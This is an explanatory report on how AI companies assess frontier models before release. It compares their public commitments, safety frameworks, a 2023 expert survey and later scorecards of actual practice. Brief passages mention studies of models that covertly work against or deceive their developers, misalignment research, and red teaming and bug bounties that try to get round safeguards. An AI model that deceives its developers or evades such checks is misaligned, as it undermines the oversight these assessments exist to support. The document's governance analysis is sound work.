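# Pre-deployment risk assessment at AI companies: stated support and actual practice

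## What pre-deployment risk assessment is and what AI companies have promised

Pre-deployment risk assessment is a company's structured judgement, before it releases an AI model, of what harm the model could cause and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who has access, or protecting its files from theft. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all build or try to build frontier models.

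Companies often use a new model for their own coding and research, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it to the public, and sometimes they never release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Many large developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. A framework usually sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

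### One model from first test to launch

The chapters of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* roughly follow the steps a company would take between training a new model and selling access to it: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether to accept them, mitigate them, and report. Other companies arrange the work a little differently. No company appears to have published the full cost of an assessment, so anyone estimating it has to work from related activities, some of which are poor comparisons.

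The work starts with a list of the ways M could cause severe harm. Specialists write threat models, which describe plausible paths from something M can do to a catastrophe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. The most common entries are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies add self-replication, mass persuasion, or a model that deceives its developers. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered five areas, while that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, covered two. The list determines what anyone tests for later. Making it takes expert time and almost no computing power, and much of it probably carries over from the previous model.

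Dangerous capability evaluations come next. They test whether M can do something that would enable severe harm. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers also have to work to bring out M's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. If they give M a poor prompt or no tools, they will record a lower ability than a determined misuser would get out of it.

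Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of the computing cost, though neither tests for danger. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, took 3,069 runs across nine models and cost $125,606, or about $14,000 a model. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests models on earth science, one full run cost $3,272 on Claude Fable 5 and $43 on a small Google model. A real assessment could cost many times as much, because it would repeat its tests with different prompts and tools, and on versions of M with and without safeguards. But even a hundred evaluations at the AutoformBench average would come to $1.4 million at the prices outsiders pay. The difficulty of the problems pushes this estimate up, because more than half of the AutoformBench money went on problems that at most one model could solve, and tests for dangerous capabilities tend to be about that hard.

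People and calendar time are scarcer. A trial with human novices can go only as fast as the novices work. Third-party testing, done by outsiders such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, also requires contracts and access arrangements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. If all six work full time, that is two person-years on one family of questions. The project covers models in training and internal use, so it goes deeper than a check on one launch, and most launches will get less staff time.

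The company then tests the safeguards it plans to ship with M. The main method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully to find weaknesses. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways round its protections, and the programme has had hundreds of participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the bounties on its biological-weapons filters ran for nearly five months, from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Anthropic has since built an automated system meant to find at least as much as all those participants combined, which could make this step much shorter if it works as intended. Running safeguards also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% on the training runs where the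 company now requires it.

Once the company has results, it compares M with its thresholds, which takes judgment. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted by METR, is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's equivalent in 2025 was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". If novices using M complete a third more of a laboratory protocol than novices without it, someone has to decide whether a third is meaningful. The evidence can also be incomplete. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model "may meet" its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The comparison itself takes some hours of senior people's time. Meeting a threshold can demand far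 more of the company, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even while a model is still in development.

The company then decides whether and how to release M. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, one report on capabilities and another on safeguards inform the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review it, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee it. The company can launch M, launch it to a restricted group, add safeguards and test again, or hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The drawback at this stage is delay, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

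The harm from a delay depends on the competition. Anthropic recently put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. That pause came before training, so it shows how much lost weeks matter rather than how long an assessment takes. The computing bill for M's tests looks small compared with such a delay.

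Last, the company publishes a system card (or "model card" at some companies), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Writing one takes staff time that nobody seems to have measured. For scale, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document that covers several models, has more than 65 pages just on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

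### What the companies promised

The promises come in three layers, and nearly all of them began as voluntary commitments: public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. (Some legal duties now overlap with them.)

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. They agreed to

- red-team their models, inside and outside the company;
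- share information on risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the files that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks;
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

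The companies' 2023 voluntary commitments are clearest about testing before release in the fact sheet and in the introduction to the full text. In the fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The introduction to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. The numbered commitment on red teaming does not include the word "before". In it, companies promise to develop a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The reporting commitment is firmer. Companies will "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations they conducted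 and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. A natural reading puts the testing before the launch.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They signed a slightly different text, with a new clause on which models it covers (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, Reuters, 2024).

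The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further. The British and Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 original signatories: all seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere and IBM from the second, and xAI, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more have joined since.

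AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies to assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They will set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them. If they cannot keep a risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments on outside involvement are weaker. Companies reaffirm external red teaming as a current best practice, but they will consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risk.

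The companies' own frameworks are the third layer, and the oldest of them predates the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The company has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI adopted its *Preparedness Framework* the same year, and the second version (2025) bars the deployment of a model that reaches a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

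By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, and all but Cohere's, Magic's and Nvidia's set conditions for halting a deployment. These counts cover only what the companies wrote, and several have since revised their frameworks.

### Four ways to fall short

A company can fail to assess M properly in several ways, and critics often don't distinguish between them. These failures require different evidence to establish and probably different remedies.

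A company's leaders can support a practice without the company promising to follow it. An executive may sincerely believe that outsiders should test every powerful model, while the company has committed only to explaining whether they do. A survey can measure that belief, but the company breaks no promise if it skips outside testing and explains that it did. Amodei's recent call for a law requiring risk assessments is also a statement of support. It adds nothing to Anthropic's existing commitments unless a legislature acts.

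When most people accuse a company of hypocrisy, they mean that it promised something and didn't do it. Students of organisations use the word "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a formal policy but doesn't change its daily work to match. The clearest cases involve promises to publish, because a missing document is enough to show that the promise wasn't kept. Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu.ai all signed the Seoul commitments, but none of them is among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published a framework by December 2025, well after the deadline.

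For most other promises, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company did nothing or acted without disclosing it. If the company tests M thoroughly but doesn't publish the results, the public record looks the same as if it had tested nothing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 White House signatories on public documents. It notes that, apart from the reporting commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so a low score can reflect silence as well as neglect. Companies have good reasons for some of this silence, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen is itself a hazard.

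A company can also assess M so weakly that the result could not have changed the launch decision, and still publish a long and candid system card. The testers may have had only two days, or a version of M that differed from the one on sale. They may have made little effort at elicitation, a subject that only seven of METR's twelve frameworks address. The threshold may be so vague that no result would count as crossing it, or the launch date may have been fixed before the results came in. For any assessment, it is useful to ask which result would have delayed the launch and who had the authority to delay it.

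## What experts agreed to in principle

Before the White House commitments, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked people who build and study advanced AI what the companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that they invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey is probably still the most direct evidence that people inside AI companies support assessing a model before its release.

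The survey had 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as AGI labs because they say they want to build AGI, and Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and the rest were optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement.

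Pre-deployment risk assessment received the most support. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed that labs should make extensive efforts to identify and assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it. Three somewhat agreed and one neither agreed nor disagreed, for 98% agreement overall and a mean score of 1.9. Dangerous capability evaluations, third-party audits, external red teaming and restrictions on how people can use a model also reached 98% agreement.

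A majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Every statement described something labs should do, so any respondents inclined to agree would have raised all the scores. A better baseline for risk assessment's score of 1.9 is therefore the average across all statements, 1.39, rather than zero. Risk assessment still stands out by that comparison, but less than one would expect from the 98% figure.

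The 41 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic about pre-deployment risk assessment. But even if all of them had disagreed with it, 50 of the 92 invited experts (54%) would still have supported it. The same may not hold for experts the researchers did not invite.

### Support for the more demanding practices

Support was lower for statements that companies should do more than one assessment before a single launch. The appendix to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* breaks the scores down by where respondents worked.

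| AI labs should... | All | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0 of 51 |
| commission outside audits before deployment | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1 of 51 |
| pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2 of 51 |
| publish results of internal risk assessments | 1.43 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1 of 37 |
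| treat significant updates like new models | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 7 of 51 |
| treat internal deployment like external deployment | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 3 of 36 |
| notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 5 of 51 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5 of 38 |

Under the statements on updates and internal deployment, labs should assess risk in those cases too. Nobody had objected to assessing a model before deployment, but seven people objected to repeating the assessment when a company significantly changes the model. A company may update a model several times between major launches, and its staff may use a new model for weeks before any customer does. Someone who wants one careful assessment per launch has therefore agreed to much less work than someone who wants one for each significant change and each new use.

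The effort a practice requires does not fully explain its score. An outside audit is expensive to arrange but scored 1.8, while telling a government about a forthcoming model takes very little work and scored 0.9. Some of the reluctance to notify governments may come from unclear wording, since the statement did not say which state actor a lab should notify. The researchers offered that explanation for a similar item, on registering large training runs with a government, which scored 1.1. Respondents may also have worried about what a government would do with the information. The survey did not ask for reasons, so the scores cannot confirm either explanation.

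Unlike the other expensive practices, pausing had strong support, scoring 1.6 with 92% in favour, even though it could cost a company more than anything else in the table. The wording probably helped, because the statement applied only to "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities and left respondents to decide what that meant. A company executive could fully agree with it and never have a model that met their threshold.

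### Differences between lab staff and outsiders

Schuett and colleagues found that AI lab staff agreed more than outsiders across the survey as a whole. The lab staff's mean score was 1.54, significantly higher than the 1.36 for civil society (think tanks and non-profits) and the 1.16 for academics.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The groups had 25, 13 and 13 members, and the test of overall agreement appears to have treated each person's forty-odd answers as if they came from forty-odd people. If each person counted once, the test statistic for groups of 25 and 13 could not exceed 325, but the reported value is 325,295. People who agree with one safety practice tend to agree with the next, so treating their answers as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

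The reported averages are hard to reproduce. A simple mean of the fifty item scores in the appendix to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* is about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. The appendix counts 11 academics and 11 people from civil society instead of 13 of each, which may explain some of the mismatch, but it counts the same 25 lab staff. It is safer to conclude that lab staff supported these practices about as much as everyone else did, which is still notable because their employers would have to pay for them.

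No single statement showed a statistically significant difference between sectors. The two most relevant differences here are on pausing, where lab staff averaged 1.4 and the others 1.9, and on notifying a state actor, where lab staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. The gap on pausing is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be notable if the researchers had asked only that question. With fifty statements, one gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also warn that tests on such small groups may miss real differences.

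Lab staff in the survey were less supportive than outsiders of stopping development, telling governments about a deployment and registering large training runs with a state. They were more supportive of publishing risk assessments, giving independent researchers access, and letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.2, against about 0.3 for everyone else). If these gaps are real, people in the labs may have been comfortable with scrutiny from their peers and less comfortable with measures that could take decisions away from the company. A larger survey would have to confirm the pattern.

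### From agreement to action

The 98% figure is weak evidence that companies would assess their models properly, partly because of who answered. Respondents spoke for themselves, not their employers. The researchers looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, which is sensible for finding best practices but tells us little about the people who set launch dates. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, twelve listed an AI lab as their affiliation, eleven of them Google DeepMind and one Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, although some of the 18 anonymous respondents may have worked there.

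Respondents also didn't have to say how many weeks of delay they would accept for an assessment, or whether they would still accept them with a competitor about to launch. The statements didn't specify when the practices should start, either. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledges that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now, and others as meaning in three to five years or as AGI gets closer. Someone in the second group could have strongly agreed in 2023 and seen no inconsistency in a thin assessment that summer.

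The researchers drew some of their statements, including the top one on pre-deployment risk assessment, from existing company practice. They wrote at the time that AI labs "already conduct extensive pre-deployment risk assessments". A lab employee who believed this could endorse the statement without asking their employer to change anything. Agreement with a practice that nobody yet followed would have been stronger evidence of a willingness to accept new burdens.

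The researchers suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and say that more specific statements would probably have scored lower. Their results offer some support for this. "Assess risks before deployment" scored 1.9, while a statement specifying that this includes significant updates scored 1.1. A statement that named a minimum number of testing days, or a person with authority to stop the launch, might have scored even lower.

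The survey paper calls the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". The survey was meant to find practices with broad support, so that others could work out the details and turn them into standards. The paper describes a process in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and governments eventually put the standards into law, though in practice the steps often overlap. On this view, knowing that almost nobody disputes the principle is useful because a drafting committee can then spend its time on the details.

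This is a good reply to anyone who calls the survey worthless, but it doesn't help with the prediction, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They wrote that it "seems unlikely" that individual labs followed every practice to a sufficient degree, and urged labs to look for gaps. Some of the invited experts also doubted that agreement would be enough. At a workshop on 5 May 2023, which 21 of the invited experts attended, a central theme was the need for enforcement, with a third party checking that labs followed the practices. Participants also listed obstacles to spreading good practice, including competitive racing and the worry that a documented risk could later be used against a lab in court.

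### How far people overstate what they would pay

Economists have for decades studied a related problem called hypothetical bias, in which people tend to say they would pay more for something than they do pay when real money is involved. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 observations from 28 studies, each of which used the same method to obtain hypothetical and actual values. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, so in a typical study people would say they would pay $135 for something they would actually buy for $100. That is smaller than the factor of two or three that many people had assumed, though the distribution was heavily skewed, with some much larger ratios.

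Other reviews give different figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average overstatement at 21%. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that hypothetical values were on average 3.2 times as high as real ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for higher-valued products. If the same is true at AI companies, people would overstate their support most for the costliest measures, such as holding back a finished model.

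If the median ratio of 1.35 applied to delay, which is a very crude assumption, an executive who said a proper assessment was worth a six-week delay would actually accept about four and a half weeks. The company would still do an assessment, but a shorter one. Hypothetical bias of that size therefore looks too small to turn near-unanimous support into neglect, although a ratio of three would cut the six weeks to two.

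The comparison is loose in any case, because the 2023 respondents named no amount and were not being asked to pay. In the valuation studies, people state a price for something that they, or people like them, would buy. In the GovAI survey, academics were recommending a cost for companies to bear, and most lab staff were recommending one for their employer. That could make it even easier to agree than in the studies. It also means that a company's failure to act need not show that anyone exaggerated, since the respondents may have meant what they said but had no control over the launch.

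A more predictive survey would ask the people who approve launches how long they would delay a particular model to resolve a particular uncertainty, and would vary what a competitor was doing in the scenario. Their answers would still be hypothetical, but someone could compare the delays they stated with the company's later behaviour.

### Surveys since 2023

No later survey appears to have put the same fifty statements to lab staff, academics and civil society, so the 98% figure dates from about six weeks after GPT-4's release. Newer evidence comes from other respondents, who were asked different questions.

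*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is larger than the 2023 expert survey, but it asked its 272 experts to judge 24 risks over several rounds and did not measure support for particular company practices. Among the American public, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89% of adults support requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Fifty-three per cent support it strongly, compared with 84% of the 2023 experts when asked a similar question about third-party audits. Four in five adults would also let the federal government block a risky release, which goes well beyond notifying a state actor.

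The closest recent survey of the companies themselves is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an advocacy non-profit, sent companies questions about outside testing, internal deployment and other safety practices, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. It then gave the replies and public documents to seven reviewers, two of whom, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had answered the 2023 survey. The index concludes that public messaging from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". These are judgements by reviewers who chose their own weights, not measurements of how often companies break their promises.

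The index also shows that companies have attached conditions to their support for a pause. In 2023, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, with no condition about competitors. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on identical and verifiable terms. A pause on those terms is much less likely than the one the 2023 respondents supported, although Anthropic's recent training delay suggests that such conditions do not rule out smaller pauses.

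The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reports companies' answers on whether outside safety tests came before or after a model's broad use inside the company. OpenAI said it completed them afterwards, while another company said they came before. OpenAI's answer is compatible with assessing every model before public release, and so with the statement that nobody opposed in 2023. It fits poorly with treating internal deployment like external deployment, which 28 of the 36 people who answered that question supported.

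An anonymous survey of employees may soon provide better evidence. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for people in the AI industry, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to describe how their employers evaluate concerns and what stops people from raising them. It has promised to publish a report but does not plan to compare companies.

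## How much of the promised practice appears in public records

Outsiders mostly have to learn how the companies test their models from what the companies publish, although a survey of employees might one day show this too. Several groups have read the published documents closely enough to score each company.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had released about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, technical reports and blog posts. They searched by hand and then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents they had missed. They ignored press reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence behind its own score. A company got a point for each indicator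 that its documents showed it had met.

Two of the researchers separately judged 16 companies on 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls 75.6% substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so the result is roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

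One indicator, for example, scored the range of risks that red teaming covers. A company needed evidence for all five areas named in the commitment: chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. Amazon described several rounds of red teaming on safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness, but the scorers found nothing on self-copying or tool use and gave no point. Meta's red teaming covered weapons and privacy, among other risks, but Meta also got no point because the same two areas were missing. OpenAI got the point because the system card for its o1 model covered all five areas.

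Anthropic also passed, although the paper's stated reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The scorers credit Anthropic elsewhere with evaluating autonomous replication, so it may well have earned the point, but readers can't confirm that from this entry. Only two of the sixteen companies passed, so reading one entry more generously or strictly would change the result considerably.

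On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30 (83.3%), and Apple the fewest, with four (13.3%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it. Google's score of 76.7% predates the dispute over missing safety documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

The average somewhat overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them don't make models that produce audio or images, and the scorers gave each all four points for labelling such content. Palantir also got three points for protecting model weights because, as far as the scorers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Excluding these 35 points, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445, or just under 50%. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and another for describing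 what its models can do, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

Palantir's points also explain why the paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and 17% if it gets zero. The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed, since Palantir's marks were not for any security practice. But it is weak evidence of how well the companies protect their models, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it.

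### The indicators closest to risk assessment

Five of the 30 indicators concern testing a model for harm or reporting the results. The companies scored lower on these than on the rubric as a whole.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Red teaming by the company's own staff | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Red teaming by outsiders | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
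| Red teaming that covers all the named risks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Published safety evaluations for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Published results of adversarial testing | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

The companies earned 27 of the 80 possible points, or 34%. OpenAI and Anthropic met all five indicators, and the other fourteen earned 17 of their 70 possible points, or 24%. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce met none.

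Some of the companies that scored zero had done relevant work. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it scored zero because its documents didn't show that these covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, and scored zero for a similar reason. Amazon described its methods of adversarial testing but not the results. A company could therefore score zero whether it did no testing or tested carefully but described the work imprecisely.

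Companies could also earn points by doing fairly little. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned theirs for outside red teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a multi-company event. Taking part is some evidence that a company is open to outside testers, but much weaker evidence that outsiders test each of its major models before release, which is closer to what the commitment describes.

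None of the five indicators required a company to show when it did the testing, or whether a bad result could have delayed the launch. A company could have met all of them with tests finished after it decided to release. The 34% is therefore a better measure of disclosure about testing than of how often companies assessed their models properly. The share that did at least some testing is probably higher than 34%, but the share whose testing could have changed a decision may be lower, and the study's data can't show whether it is.

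The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, favour more disclosure and recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly on what they have done. One of them also had a role in the European Union's code of practice for AI, a role they describe as unrelated. Their preference for disclosure shows in their decision to score silence as zero, though they state that decision and publish a reason for every score.

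Eight companies have published or discussed their own accounts of how they meet the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disputed some of the claims. Meta counted its public documents on models as sharing information with companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but the researchers couldn't find a statement that the rewards covered its AI systems. Both readings are at least arguable, because the White House never said what evidence would be enough. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done to meet them, but noted that such a page doesn't prove that the actions meet any particular standard.

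### Whether the promised frameworks exist, and what is in them

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check than most of the White House ones because it called for a public document by a fixed date. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against corner-cutting in AI, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade.

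Counting a company as failing if it missed any part puts companies with incomplete frameworks in the same group as those with none. The F grades separate the two somewhat better. The Midas Project also faulted companies that had published frameworks, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague thresholds, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. These are one campaigning group's judgements, though anyone can check whether a framework exists.

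Some companies missed the deadline but published a framework later. By December 2025, ten of the original 16 appeared on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

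*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much companies commit to in the frameworks they have published. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, how it sets limits on them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

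Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
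| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling shows that companies could triple the median score by adopting provisions that a competitor has already accepted in writing. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling is lowest for analysing risks and setting limits, the part closest to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed, so a model could pass every promised test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody tested for.

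The percentages depend heavily on the standard used, though. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using an earlier proposal co-written by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The companies never promised to meet those criteria, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. The score also can't be compared with the 53% for the White House commitments, where the scorers used what they considered a minimum standard. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

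A framework score is also based only on what a company promises, as the study acknowledges. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph on audits, even if it never hired an auditor. A company that ignored an ambitious framework would score higher than one that followed a modest framework exactly. The scores still help predict behaviour in one way, because a company is unlikely to hold back a model under a rule it hasn't written.

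### Grading assessments of current models

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. For the risk assessment area, the institute asked reviewers to judge the assessments companies had carried out on their current flagship models and to disregard stated commitments. The six indicators in this area are dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps human users cause harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

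| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

(One sentence in the index gives OpenAI an overall C+. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and both the scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give a C.)

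The reviewers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other companies because all three document their evaluations, try systematically to elicit their models' abilities, work with outside testers and pay for reports of flaws. Part of the elicitation uses versions of a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because a refusal could hide an ability that a misuser might later unlock. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for models that could automate AI research or scheme against their developers. Google DeepMind gave less detail in its model cards.

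Meta had increased its internal and external testing but hadn't evaluated its model for manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including weak elicitation and no data on whether its model could do AI research. The other four companies gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess.

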